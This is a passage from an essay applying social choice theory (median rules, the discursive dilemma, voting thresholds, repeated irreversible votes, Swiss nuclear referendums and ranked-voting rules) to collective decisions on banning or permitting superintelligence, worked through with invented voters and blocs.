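Misreporting may not be the most serious danger. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, treats tactical voting as one of many ways to manipulate a group decision and thinks social choice theorists have given it too much attention. Other ways include asking loaded questions and deciding whose views count. Baum is writing about how to choose an AI system's values, but the point also applies to a vote on whether to build superintelligence. A government that could choose the electorate or write the question would have less need to misreport its ranking.

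### Why the median is safe from misreporting

The theorem's first condition allows voters to have any ranking. If all rankings are instead single-peaked on a line that everyone knows, choosing the median favourite gives nobody a reason to lie. Hervé Moulin showed this in 1980 and described the whole family of similar rules.

Suppose five states must agree on the length of a halt, and their ideal lengths are 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50 years. If they take the average, the result is 17 years. The state that wants 50 can claim to want 200 and raise the average to 47. If they take the median, the result is 10 years whether that state says 50 or 200. It could change the median only by naming a length below 10, which would make the halt even shorter. Likewise, a state that wants a halt shorter than 10 years could change the median only by naming a length above 10, which would make the halt longer. The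 state that wants 10 years already gets it.

Moulin also showed that organisers can add fixed votes to the count without creating an incentive to lie. The favourites of Ines, Tom, Leila, Omar and Ruth were Build, Build, Delay, Conditional and Never, and the median was Delay. Suppose the rules add three permanent votes for Never and one for Build. The median of the nine votes is now Conditional, and the result would be more permissive only if at least four of the five people favoured Build or Delay. A treaty could use this method to require broad support for building superintelligence while giving voters no reason to exaggerate.

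This protection depends on having a line that fits every voter's ranking. Maya and Jonas disagreed about whether Delay was stricter than Conditional, so any official order would misdescribe the preferences of one of them. No line fits the rankings of all 100 invented voters. If the organisers still placed Conditional between Build and Never, it would be the median favourite. But 15 of the 33 voters who want a permanent ban could name Build as their favourite, giving it 51 votes and making it the median. This would move the result from their third choice to their second.

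## Voting on whether the conditions have been met

Placing Conditional between Build and Never assumes that voters know how strict it is, but they can't fully know this in advance because Conditional leaves part of the decision to a later vote. Development stops at once, and someone must eventually judge whether it may restart. The Statement on Superintelligence requires both broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. People who want the same policy can still disagree about whether these conditions have been met, because that is partly a question of fact.

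Suppose that three invented blocs of equal size have to decide:

| Bloc | Is there scientific consensus? | Is there strong public buy-in? | Do both conditions hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| East | Yes | No | No |
| South | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

If the blocs vote on each condition separately, both pass and development may begin. If they vote once on whether both conditions hold, the vote fails and the ban continues. The results differ even though each bloc votes consistently, because only North thinks both conditions hold. East casts the deciding vote that there is consensus, and South casts the deciding vote that there is buy-in.

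The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit retell their example, in which three judges must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two judges think the contract was valid and two think the defendant's conduct would breach it, but only one thinks both. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that has to give reasons for its decisions.

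With three conditions, the group can even overrule all its members. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do this only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different claim, so each claim passes 2–1 even though all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

The Statement could lead to the same result, because "safely" and "controllably" are separate claims. A superintelligence might obey its operators perfectly and still be unsafe because they use it to seize power. If one bloc thought the safety condition was unmet, another the control condition, and a third the buy-in condition, separate votes on each would allow development that every bloc considered premature.

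### Why no voting rule removes the conflict

List and Pettit asked whether some rule other than majority voting could avoid the dilemma. They considered groups of two or more people who judge two basic claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. Each person's judgements are complete (they accept every claim or its denial), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from what they already accept). List and Pettit proved that no rule can always give the group judgements with these three properties while also meeting these conditions:

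- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such individual judgements.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap their sets of judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and the same pattern of support leads to the same answer for every claim.

Treating each of the three blocs as one voter shows why. Two of the three voters support each of these claims: there is consensus, there is buy-in, and the two conditions do not both hold. Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to accept all three claims or reject all three. Accepting all three would be contradictory. If the group rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept that both conditions hold, and therefore that there is consensus, which it has just rejected.

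List and Pettit extend the proof to larger odd groups by adding pairs of people with opposite views. For even groups, they use a tie between those who think both claims are true and those who don't.

Systematicity resembles Arrow's independence condition but is stricter, because it also requires the rule to treat every claim alike. A treaty's drafters could reasonably give up systematicity. The claim that both conditions hold follows from two other claims, so the drafters could let the answers on those two claims settle it.

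A group can also avoid the dilemma if its voters can be arranged in a row so that, for every claim, all those who accept it are on one side of those who reject it. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls this unidimensional alignment. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter agrees with the majority on every claim, so the majority's answers are consistent.

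If South denied that either condition had been met, the blocs could be ordered North, East, South, and East's view would prevail. The group would find that there was consensus but no buy-in, so the ban would continue under either method. The original blocs can't be ordered this way. Their disagreement could arise if researchers agreed on safety while the public still feared for its jobs, or if popular AI products won over the public before researchers agreed.

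### The mistakes each method makes more likely

A group that can't count on such agreement could vote on each condition and accept whatever conclusion follows. It could instead vote only on the conclusion, or require a larger majority for each condition.

Consider an invented panel of nine experts. Each has an 80% chance of being right about each condition, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that the panel would allow development is:

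| Method | If both conditions hold | If only one holds |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each condition | 96% | 1.9% |
| Majority vote on the conclusion | 81% | 0.7% |
| Seven votes out of nine on each condition | 54% | 0.02% |

Voting on the conditions first is least likely to continue the ban unnecessarily, but most likely to lift it by mistake. A vote on the conclusion is more cautious because an expert must accept both conditions to vote yes. When both hold, an expert who judges each condition correctly 80% of the time recognises this only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). With 70% accuracy, this would fall to 49%, so the panel would usually refuse permission even when both conditions held. Adding more experts of the same quality would make refusal more likely.

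The best method depends on how bad each mistake would be. If the two situations in the table are equally likely, a vote on the conclusion is better than separate majority votes when wrongly allowing development is more than about 13 times as bad as wrongly forbidding it. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone would put the ratio far higher, especially since the panel could reconsider a refusal a year later, but someone who needs a cure within that year might not.

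Real experts read the same papers and rely on the same tests, so they would often make the same mistakes. A larger majority would then offer less protection than the table suggests.

According to List and Pettit, a group judging *k* claims must require a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* for each to avoid accepting claims that contradict one another. The two conditions and the conclusion make three claims, so each would need more than two-thirds support. In the example of the three blocs, every winning claim has exactly two-thirds, so none would pass. The treaty would have to specify what happens when a question stays undecided.

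Even this threshold doesn't guarantee that most voters think both conditions have been met. If 70% think each one has been met, as few as 40% may think both have. To guarantee that a majority thinks all the conditions have been met, each would need more than 75% support if there are two, or more than about 83% if there are three.

A vote on the conclusion doesn't tell developers what to fix. If the three blocs refused permission and a company asked which condition had failed, a majority would say that consensus existed and a majority would say that buy-in existed. But if the public voted on the conditions first, the ban could be lifted even though two-thirds of the public thought at least one condition had not been met, and it would then be hard to claim strong public buy-in for lifting it.

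Timing can cause a similar conflict. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that promises tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. An agency might find scientific consensus one year and public buy-in three years later, after new research had divided the scientists again. A treaty could prevent this by requiring fresh findings on both conditions at the same time.

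### When voters care more about the result than the evidence

The nine experts all tried to answer correctly, but the 100 invented voters might not, because their answers would decide whether anyone could build superintelligence. Suppose they have adopted Conditional and are now voting on whether each condition has been met. The 36 who want to build vote yes on both, whatever the evidence, and the 33 who want a permanent ban vote no on both. The 31 who put Conditional first answer honestly. Of these, 15 think only the consensus condition has been met, and 16 think only the buy-in condition has.

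The consensus condition passes by 51 to 49 and the buy-in condition by 52 to 48, so development begins. But none of the 31 voters who judged the evidence honestly thinks both conditions hold. A single vote on the conclusion would have failed by 64 to 36.

Requiring 75% support for each condition would stop this, but it would also let the 33 opponents block development forever. Conditional would then have the same effect as Never, even if the other 67 voters were certain that both conditions held. Having an expert panel decide instead of the public would help only if the experts were not chosen for their views on the outcome.

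### How the wording of a condition moves the option

Conditional amounts to Never if no one can meet the conditions, and to Build if they are easy to meet. A small change in how the conditions are defined could move Conditional much closer to one or the other. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

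If a treaty defined scientific consensus as most researchers putting that risk below 10%, those answers would have met the condition in 2023, but they would have fallen well short if it required nine in ten researchers. The 10% threshold is also a choice, and Scher and colleagues consider a 10% risk unacceptable.

The words "will be done safely" make the Statement's condition stricter than it may look. Researchers could agree that a safe superintelligence is possible but doubt that companies in a hurry would build one. So they would have to judge the companies' behaviour as well as the technology, and expertise in machine learning might not help much with that.

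People who signed the Statement seem to have different standards. In comments that Hardin collected, Stuart Russell called for "adequate safety measures", while Yoshua Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be a power beyond human understanding or control. If he is right, no one could meet the Statement's condition on control.

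The 31 invented voters who put Conditional first could disagree in the same way. Some might prefer Never to a version with Russell's standard, and others might see Bengio's standard as effectively a permanent ban. Listing both versions on the ballot could split their votes, but if it said only "conditional", they would be voting for a policy that someone else would define later.

A strict version could also break the circle among the 100 voters. Suppose the 33 voters who want a permanent ban think no one could meet the conditions. They would then have little reason to prefer Build to Conditional. If they switched, and the 36 who want to build still saw some chance of meeting the conditions, Conditional would be the Condorcet winner. But its majority over Build would include both people who expected the ban to end and people who expected it to last forever.

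A version with conditions that were very easy to meet would do worse. The 31 voters who want real conditions would see it as little different from Build, and it would lose to Never by 64 to 36.

### Who would certify safety

Existing proposals give this judgement to very different people. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, the physicist and Future of Life Institute co-founder Tegmark compared AI regulation to the approval of medicines. Under his proposal, a developer would have to show independent experts with no financial stake that the expected harms were acceptably small. Another signatory, the former White House official Jon Wolfsthal, wrote in Hardin's press release that no one should unleash such a technology until its developers and funders knew it could not escape human control.

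| Proposal | Who would judge | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and the public, with no named body | Broad consensus on safety and control, and strong buy-in |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | The United States and China, by consensus | Left open, with several suggestions |
| Tegmark's approval agency | Independent experts | The developer's numerical estimates of harms and benefits |
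| Wolfsthal's comment, taken literally | Developers and their funders | Knowledge that the system cannot escape control |

Scher and colleagues present their draft as one way to put the Statement into practice. They suggest lifting the ban only after researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would also want an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. Governments could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power, but public buy-in isn't among the conditions listed.

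The draft's Executive Council would have to agree unanimously to amend the treaty. Its technical body would test permitted AI models and propose changes to the limits, but either country could veto those changes. Other member states could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them.

Requiring unanimity avoids one part of the discursive dilemma. Two countries that both accept each condition also both accept the pair, and vice versa, so separate votes and a single vote would give the same answer on whether to lift the ban. The countries could still agree that the ban should continue but disagree about why, if one thought only scientific consensus had been reached and the other thought only public buy-in had. Either country could also refuse to lift the ban for reasons unrelated to safety, perhaps because its rival was ahead.

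Tegmark told Shapira that he would be happy for his agency to start with one requirement, a good numerical case before launch that a system would not overthrow the US government. The Statement would apply earlier, because it would forbid development. By launch, the company would already have the system, and a dangerous one might act before it was approved. Tegmark's other example, a nuclear reactor, is closer to the Statement because the operator must calculate the risk of a meltdown before starting construction.

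### Whether anyone could meet the conditions

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued against Tegmark that the ban would prevent the research needed to end it. He said researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe just by speculating, and would have to build at least large parts of it in a controlled setting. If the law let only one approved group do so, that group would have a monopoly on a very powerful technology. Ball considers tyranny a more likely danger than an AI takeover.

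Scher and colleagues' monitored project would allow some of this research, but it could also become the monopoly that Ball fears. They reply that the present course is worse, because it would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the first superintelligence. Their draft also permits training runs below its limits, so researchers could build a record of success with weaker systems. But that record might prove little, because Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

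Zvi Mowshowitz, a signatory, collected more replies to Ball in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. One person argued that developers can prove safety before building. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and thought the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. That test is more workable, but people would have to agree on what risk is acceptable and how large the risk is. In Shapira's debate, Tegmark put the chance of losing control without regulation above 90%, while Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that killed large numbers of people at around 0.01%.

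Ball also expected the list of conditions to grow. He imagined the US Supreme Court voting on whether a future model was likely to take over the world, and predicted that all nine justices would say no. But he thought a panel that included union representatives might block the same model because it would displace workers. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, which was partly why he wanted to start with a single narrow requirement.

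Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might add unemployment to the conditions, which fits Ball's prediction. If a panel had an 80% chance of finding each condition met, independently of the others, it would find all of them met 64% of the time with two conditions, 41% with four and 21% with seven.

A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both of the Statement's conditions, and suspected that they were an excuse to block AI "more or less forever". Public buy-in is easier to achieve than this comparison suggests, since a technology can alarm some people and still have strong support from most. The comment has a better point about scientific consensus, because societies adopted most of those technologies without waiting for scientists to agree that they were safe. Tegmark answered in the debate that learning from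 mistakes works for cars but not for a technology where one mistake could be the last.

Tegmark also said the Statement was vague on purpose. Campaigners called for laws against child labour before anyone had settled the definitions, and he hoped broad agreement would similarly create the political will to work out the details. The writer Scott Alexander also defended stating a goal first and finding a specific plan later. That is a reasonable defence of a petition, but a ballot needs more detail because its result could take effect before anyone has agreed on the test.

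Ball told his critics he would have kept quiet if the Statement had said humanity should never build superintelligence. The words "until proven safe" concerned him. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed the conditions were meant to appeal to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would really have stayed silent. Ball may have meant only that a moral declaration worried him less than a rule someone might enforce. If he meant it as a ranking, he would put Conditional below both Build and Never, and voters with that view make a majority circle possible.

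Governments might also end the ban before anyone had met the conditions. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders who feared a secret foreign project could feel pressure to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. Their draft agreement lets a country withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year, the country would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, but it would have little reason to comply if it feared losing a race.

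## Repeated votes when one option cannot be undone

A country that kept a ban on superintelligence could reconsider a year later, but if it left the ban and built one, it might never be able to undo that decision. Likewise, among the four options, a later vote can end a delay, rewrite the conditions or repeal a permanent ban, but it may not be able to remove a superintelligence once it has been built. Supporters of restriction would therefore have to win every vote, because a single win for Build might be permanent.

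Suppose that a ban is in force and that each new vote has an independent chance *p* of producing a majority for Build. The chance that *n* votes in a row go against Build is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one majority for Build is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 10%, the chance that at least one vote ends the ban is 65% after ten votes and 88% after twenty. Any single vote would probably keep the ban, but a long enough series would almost certainly end it.

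### Whether the votes are independent

Successive votes would involve many of the same people, so a majority against Build this year makes another one next year more likely. In each of these invented cases, the first vote has a 10% chance of a majority for Build, but the later votes differ:

| Later votes | At least one majority for Build in ten votes | In twenty votes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with a 10% chance each time | 65% | 88% |
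| A 2% chance every time or an 18% chance every time, and nobody knows which | 52% | 66% |
| The chance halves after each vote | 19% | 19% |
| Nobody ever changes their mind | 10% | 10% |

The chance of a majority for Build could also grow, because its supporters might wait for favourable polls before calling a vote, or because good results from safety research might win people over. In the second case, a majority for Build could be the right decision, but the formula treats it the same as one that formed in a brief moment of enthusiasm.

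### When building becomes irreversible

After a vote for Build, companies would still have to assemble the chips and train a superintelligence, and a new vote could restore the ban before they finished. They might need several years after a strict halt, but only months if they had been working just below the legal limit.

Bostrom points out that AI may become part of the economy through a gradual series of advances and deployments, with no single moment of launch. Voters would then have more opportunities to stop, but they might not recognise the last one. Some steps taken long before anyone had a superintelligence would also be hard to reverse. For example, a government can confiscate chips, but it can't make researchers forget a published algorithm.

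Waiting also leads to irreversible losses. According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, which adds up to about 124 million over a two-year wait. Superintelligence would not have saved all of them, and might have saved very few in its first years. But a later vote for Build could not help the people whom an earlier one would have saved.

### How the next vote changes this one

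People who look ahead will judge Delay by what they expect to follow it. The 31 invented voters who put Conditional first rank Delay second, Never third and Build last. If they expected Build to win the vote after the delay, Delay would only postpone their worst outcome, so they would have good reason to rank Never above it. If all 31 did, the 67 to 33 majority for Delay over Never would become a 64 to 36 majority for Never.

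The result they should expect depends on which options are on the later ballot. If rankings stayed the same, Build would win a two-way vote against another delay by 69 to 31 but lose one against Never by 64 to 36.

Expectations about later votes can also be self-fulfilling. Moldovanu and Rosar (2019), in *Brexit*, model an electorate that keeps voting until it chooses an option it can't reverse. Here is a version of their model with invented figures:

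- A ban gives every voter half a point a year.
- Building gives one point a year to each voter who benefits that year, and nothing to the rest.
- In 40% of years, 60 voters out of 100 would benefit. In the other years, only 20 would. Chance decides who they are each time.
- Voters value each year at 95% of the year before.

After building, the average voter can expect 0.36 points a year, so a lasting ban would be better for the group. A voter who would benefit this year would gain half a point if the group built at once. If she thinks the ban will otherwise last, waiting is worth about 2.7 points to her in later years, and she votes to wait. If she thinks the next favourable majority will build anyway, waiting is worth only about 0.4 points, and she votes to build. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it.

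A campaign can take advantage of this by promising never to give up. Before the 2016 referendum, Nigel Farage, who wanted Britain to leave the European Union, said that a 52–48 vote to stay would be "unfinished business". Moldovanu and Rosar think such threats can encourage people to vote for the irreversible option now.

Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, found that voters may approve a project they expect to lose from overall. They fear that the group will adopt it next year anyway, when they may no longer be among those who benefit, so they vote for it now to get at least this year's gain. As a result, a group can be worse off on average than if it had to decide once and for all. This can't happen to a person deciding alone, who could always ignore the option to wait.

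Both models are about projects that help some people and hurt others. They fit voters who worry about jobs or the concentration of power better than voters who expect superintelligence to kill everyone. The second group has no reason to bring the date forward.

### Why a promise may not help

A group could try to avoid these problems by promising what it will do later. *Collective Commitment* (Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici, 2016) shows why it may be unable to agree on the promise. In this example, adapted from the paper, a ban is in force and three equal groups of voters are voting on a monitored research project. The project has an even chance of making superintelligence feasible. If it does, a second vote will decide whether to build it.

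| Group | Keep the ban | Research only | Research, then building |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | −2 | 1 |

At the second vote, B and C would choose to build. Starting the research is therefore a gamble worth −0.5 to both A and C, so they vote it down. Compared with the ban, A and B would both prefer research with a binding promise never to build. But B and C prefer research without the promise to research with it, and A and C prefer the ban to research without the promise. The three plans form a majority cycle.

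Roessler and colleagues prove that when a group decides everything by simple majority and some plan would beat the result it reaches without promises, there is always a cycle that includes that plan and that result. A promise can help if the rules for making it differ from the rules for the later decision, for example if breaking it requires a larger majority.

### Learning by waiting and learning by trying

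In the models of Messner and Polborn and of Moldovanu and Rosar, voters learn more about their interests even if they do nothing. In Strulovici's *Learning While Voting* (2009), by contrast, a group chooses between a safe policy and a risky one, and each person finds out whether the risky policy suits them only while the group is trying it.

Voters then fear two outcomes. In the "loser trap", so many people do well that they make the policy permanent, and those who do badly can't get out. In "winner frustration", people who do well lose the policy because the rest vote to end it. Both fears make people less willing to experiment than if they decided alone. In a very large group, where one vote can hardly affect later decisions, people vote as if there were nothing to learn. Requiring unanimity for the risky policy removes the loser trap but makes winner frustration worse.

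Strulovici proposes a required majority that rises over time on a schedule fixed at the start. If the policy is good for the group, more people should discover over time that they benefit from it, so it should be able to win the larger majorities. A treaty could apply this idea to AI by allowing increasingly capable systems in stages, with each stage requiring broader support than the last.

That would work only while a majority could still switch the experiment off. Strulovici finds that groups using simple majority give up experiments too early when news about them comes only as pleasant surprises. When the surprises are unpleasant, groups may stop too early or too late, and with superintelligence stopping too late could be fatal. Dean Ball argues that nobody can establish safety without building at least part of the system, which would make some learning by trying unavoidable. If he is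 wrong and researchers can learn enough from weaker systems, waiting is more valuable.

*Collective experimentation* reports a laboratory test in which groups that used simple majority votes did better than groups that used the rule that was best in theory, which allowed no votes in the middle of an experiment.

Waiting can also mean looking for a better proposal. Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, consider a committee that sees one proposal at a time and either accepts it or waits for the next. A treaty council judging successive plans for a safe superintelligence would be in a similar position. The committee wastes time rejecting good proposals if the required majority is too high, and accepts poor ones too early if the majority is too low.

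Compte and Jehiel find that, for large, patient committees, the best voting threshold equals the chance that a member does better than average from a proposal. This is a simple majority when members are as likely to do better than average as worse, and it is never unanimity.

This conflicts with the two models of irreversible projects, which generally favour a higher majority. Moldovanu and Rosar attribute the difference to the payoffs in each model. In a search, the committee should always accept a sufficiently good proposal, because accepting it brings a single lasting payoff. In their own model, benefits and losses keep changing after the decision, so it can be best never to take the irreversible option, however attractive it looks now. People may disagree about the right majority for Build because they disagree about which of these situations they are in.

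### A higher majority for building

The simplest remedy is to require a larger share of the vote to choose Build than to choose waiting. Montenegro required 55% for independence in 2006, whereas Britain's vote to leave the EU required only a simple majority. In Messner and Polborn's main case, the best threshold is between 63.6% and 66.7%. A simple majority is the worst of the rules they compare, which include unanimity. If the group has some chance of reversing the project, the best threshold is still between 63.6% and 75%.

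These figures assume that every voter is equally likely to gain or lose, that good and bad projects are equally common, and that voters' interests can change completely between votes. Messner and Polborn find that the best threshold moves towards a simple majority as interests become more stable, because voters learn less by waiting. Moldovanu and Rosar, however, find that a higher threshold can matter more when the same people tend to keep benefiting. In their model, the total number who benefit still varies from year to year, so waiting remains useful, but those who benefit today are more eager to act.

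Moldovanu and Rosar also find that setting the threshold too low can be much worse than setting it too high. In the example with invented points, requiring 61 votes would prevent the self-fulfilling rush to build, since no more than 60 people ever benefit at once. But the right threshold depends on facts about superintelligence that nobody would know.

The main objection to a high threshold is that it lets a minority keep a ban in force, as the 75% requirement for each condition did. The minority could also demand favours in return for its consent. Under a two-thirds rule among the UN's 193 member states, 65 governments could do this, and they might represent only a small share of the world's people.

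A high threshold for any change in policy would have the opposite effect today, because development is the status quo. The 64 invented voters who prefer Never to Build would fall short of two-thirds, and development would continue. The rule would have to apply to Build by name, whatever the current policy is. Supporters of Build would see that as biased against them, and they would have a say in adopting the rule.

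A two-thirds threshold might not prevent Build from winning, because 69 of the 100 invented voters support it over Conditional. Messner and Polborn also show that a higher threshold can make voters approve some projects sooner. Voters who would lose from a project this year may still support it if it is good on average, because they fear it will never pass if they reject it now.

### Longer intervals and second votes

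A minimum interval between votes reduces the number of chances to choose Build. If each vote has an independent 10% chance of producing a majority for Build, twenty yearly votes have an 88% chance of producing at least one, compared with 34% for four votes held five years apart.

But if researchers proved superintelligence safe a few months after a vote, a required interval between votes would make people wait years for the benefits. Supporters of Build could also tell undecided voters that this was their only chance until the next decade. If the interval also applied after a vote for Build, it would be dangerous, because that is when people might most urgently need to change their minds. An interval is also hard to enforce against the body that sets it, as the UN showed when it reopened the cloning question less than five weeks after postponing it for two years.

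Another remedy is to require two successive majorities for Build. After the Brexit referendum, the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested that leaving should have required two popular votes at least two years apart, followed by a 60% vote in the House of Commons. If each vote independently has a 10% chance of producing a majority for Build, the chance of two in a row at some point in twenty votes is about 16%. If opinion changes slowly, though, the second vote will mostly repeat the first and offer much less protection.

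In Moldovanu and Rosar's model, a second vote also prevents the self-fulfilling rush. After a vote to wait, a yes in the next vote only makes building possible later. Voting yes brings no immediate benefit, so voters consider only whether making building possible would lead to a better future than waiting. If it wouldn't, they keep voting to wait. This works with simple majorities, so nobody has to find the right threshold.

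Requiring two successive votes for Build causes a delay even when building is the right choice. Moldovanu and Rosar prove that if the group should sometimes build, two successive votes can't produce the best policy. Raising the majority required in both votes often makes this worse. Rivals would also learn from a first vote for Build that the ban might soon end, and some might start work before the second vote.

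Moldovanu and Rosar suggest another rule, under which either side wins permanently if its lead is large enough, and otherwise the group votes again. This avoids many of the delays, but it works only if a large defeat for Build is final. A legislature can usually repeal a ban that an earlier one declared permanent, and the ban's opponents would know this. The rule might work for a referendum on leaving a union, where politicians may accept a heavy defeat for a generation. But a company with a new technique and billions of dollars at stake would have little reason to stop campaigning.

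### Swiss votes on nuclear power

Switzerland has voted repeatedly on halting nuclear power and then reconsidered the halt. On September 23, 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster, voters accepted a ten-year moratorium on new plants but rejected a phase-out.

| Year | Proposal | Yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Ten-year moratorium on new plants | 54.5% | Accepted |
| 1990 | Phase-out of nuclear power | 47.1% | Rejected |
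| 2003 | New moratorium, with limits on extending the life of old reactors | 41.6% | Rejected |
| 2003 | Phase-out of nuclear power | 33.7% | Rejected |
| 2016 | Ban on new plants and a 45-year limit on existing reactors | 45.8% | Rejected |
| 2017 | Energy law that included a ban on new plants | 58.2% | Accepted |

The 1990 moratorium is a close match for Delay. It gave the Swiss ten years to decide, and it won about seven percentage points more support than the phase-out, so some people clearly wanted a delay without wanting an end to nuclear power. The moratorium expired in 2000, and almost three years later voters rejected a new one. In 2008, power companies applied to build new plants. The government suspended the applications after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, and the 2017 law then banned new plants but set no closing dates for the old ones.

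The results don't look like independent draws. Support for a phase-out fell between 1990 and 2003 as Chernobyl grew more distant, and opinion shifted again after Fukushima. The proposals also differed. The 2017 law contained many other measures, such as support for renewable energy, so the 58.2% vote for it doesn't measure support for the ban alone.

The proposals of 1990, 2003 and 2016 would have changed the constitution, so they needed a majority of the cantons as well as of the voters. The 2017 ban was part of an ordinary law, so it needed only a majority of the voters, and another ordinary law can remove it. In August 2025 the government proposed removing it, in response to a popular initiative to allow every climate-friendly way of generating electricity. Opponents of a law lifting the ban can force another referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures.

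Swiss voters had time to change their minds about nuclear power because a plant takes many years to plan and build. If they lifted the ban and regretted it, they could restore it long before a new reactor started up. They could also shut down a finished reactor, although they would still have the radioactive waste. Voters who permitted superintelligence might have much less time to reverse their decision.

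### Two more years of talks on autonomous weapons

In November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. They pledged to "elaborate" on it by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026.

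The talks take place under a weapons convention that 128 countries have ratified. The convention requires consensus, so any one of these countries can block an agreement. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and said that most countries supported work towards a treaty.

Consensus is an extreme form of the higher majority, but here it is required to restrict the weapons, so states may keep developing them until everyone agrees to stop. Extending the talks therefore differs from Delay, which would halt development while people decided. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already been used in some conflicts. Humanitarian groups fear that such weapons could soon be too common to regulate easily. If that happens, enough postponements would in effect decide against a restriction.

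The rule has a purpose, since a treaty that the main military powers refused to join would not cover many of the most advanced weapons. The extension at least keeps those powers in the talks. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that others might see the glass as half empty. Max Tegmark complained that states had agreed just to talk for a 14th year. If talks on superintelligence followed the same rule, a single government that wanted to build it could keep development legal by agreeing every two years to go on talking.

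## How the main counting rules treat the same rankings

Consensus lets one government keep the status quo in place. Most other counting rules give a group a way to decide, but they can reach different decisions from the same ballots. Here again are the rankings of the 100 invented voters:

- 36 voters: Build, Conditional, Delay, Never
- 31 voters: Conditional, Delay, Never, Build
- 33 voters: Never, Build, Conditional, Delay

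| Rule | How it picks a winner | Count for the 100 voters | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first choices | Build 36, Never 33, Conditional 31, Delay 0 | Build |
| Two-round runoff | The top two meet in a second vote | Never 64, Build 36 | Never |
| Instant runoff | Drop the option with the fewest first choices, transfer its ballots, repeat | Delay drops out, then Conditional; Never 64, Build 36 | Never |
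| Borda | 3, 2, 1 and 0 points by rank | Conditional 198, Build 174, Never 130, Delay 98 | Conditional |
| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat | Most votes against: Build 64, Never 67, Conditional 69, Delay 100 | Build |
| Ranked pairs | Accept majorities from the largest down, skipping any that would complete a circle | Skips Never over Build, 64–36 | Build |
| Schulze | Compare chains of majorities | Build to Never 67, Never to Build 64 | Build |

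Build, Conditional and Never each win under at least one rule. Delay, which everyone ranks below Conditional, loses under every rule. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls the choice of method "itself a value judgment", and here that choice determines whether anyone may build superintelligence.

### How ranked pairs and Schulze break the circle

Ranked pairs goes through the six majorities in order of size:

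1. Conditional over Delay, 100–0: accept.
2. Build over Conditional and Build over Delay, both 69–31: accept.
3. Conditional over Never and Delay over Never, both 67–33: accept.
4. Never over Build, 64–36: skip, because Build is already above Conditional, and Conditional above Never.

The result is Build, Conditional, Delay, Never. The rule has to overrule some majority to get a ranking, and it overrules the smallest one.

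Markus Schulze's method reaches the same ranking differently. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) defines the strength of a chain of majorities as the strength of its weakest link. One option finishes above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. Build loses to Never directly, but it beats Conditional with 69 votes and Conditional beats Never with 67, which makes a chain of strength 67. Never's strongest chain to Build is the direct one, with 64, so Build finishes above Never. Every chain to Build has to end with that link, so none is stronger than 64, and Build also finishes above Conditional and Delay.

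The Never option wins both runoffs but comes last under ranked pairs and Schulze. It wins the runoffs because it faces Build in the final count, and Build is the only one of the other three options that it beats head-to-head.

Build's win is also fragile. In its worst defeat, Build loses to an option that everyone outside its group of 36 prefers, and the same is true of Conditional and Never with their groups. With these rankings, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze therefore all pick the option with the largest group, as plurality does. If two of Build's 36 joined Never's group, the groups would be 34 for Build, 31 for Conditional and 35 for Never, and Never would win under all four rules.

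### Extra votes, extra versions and blank spaces

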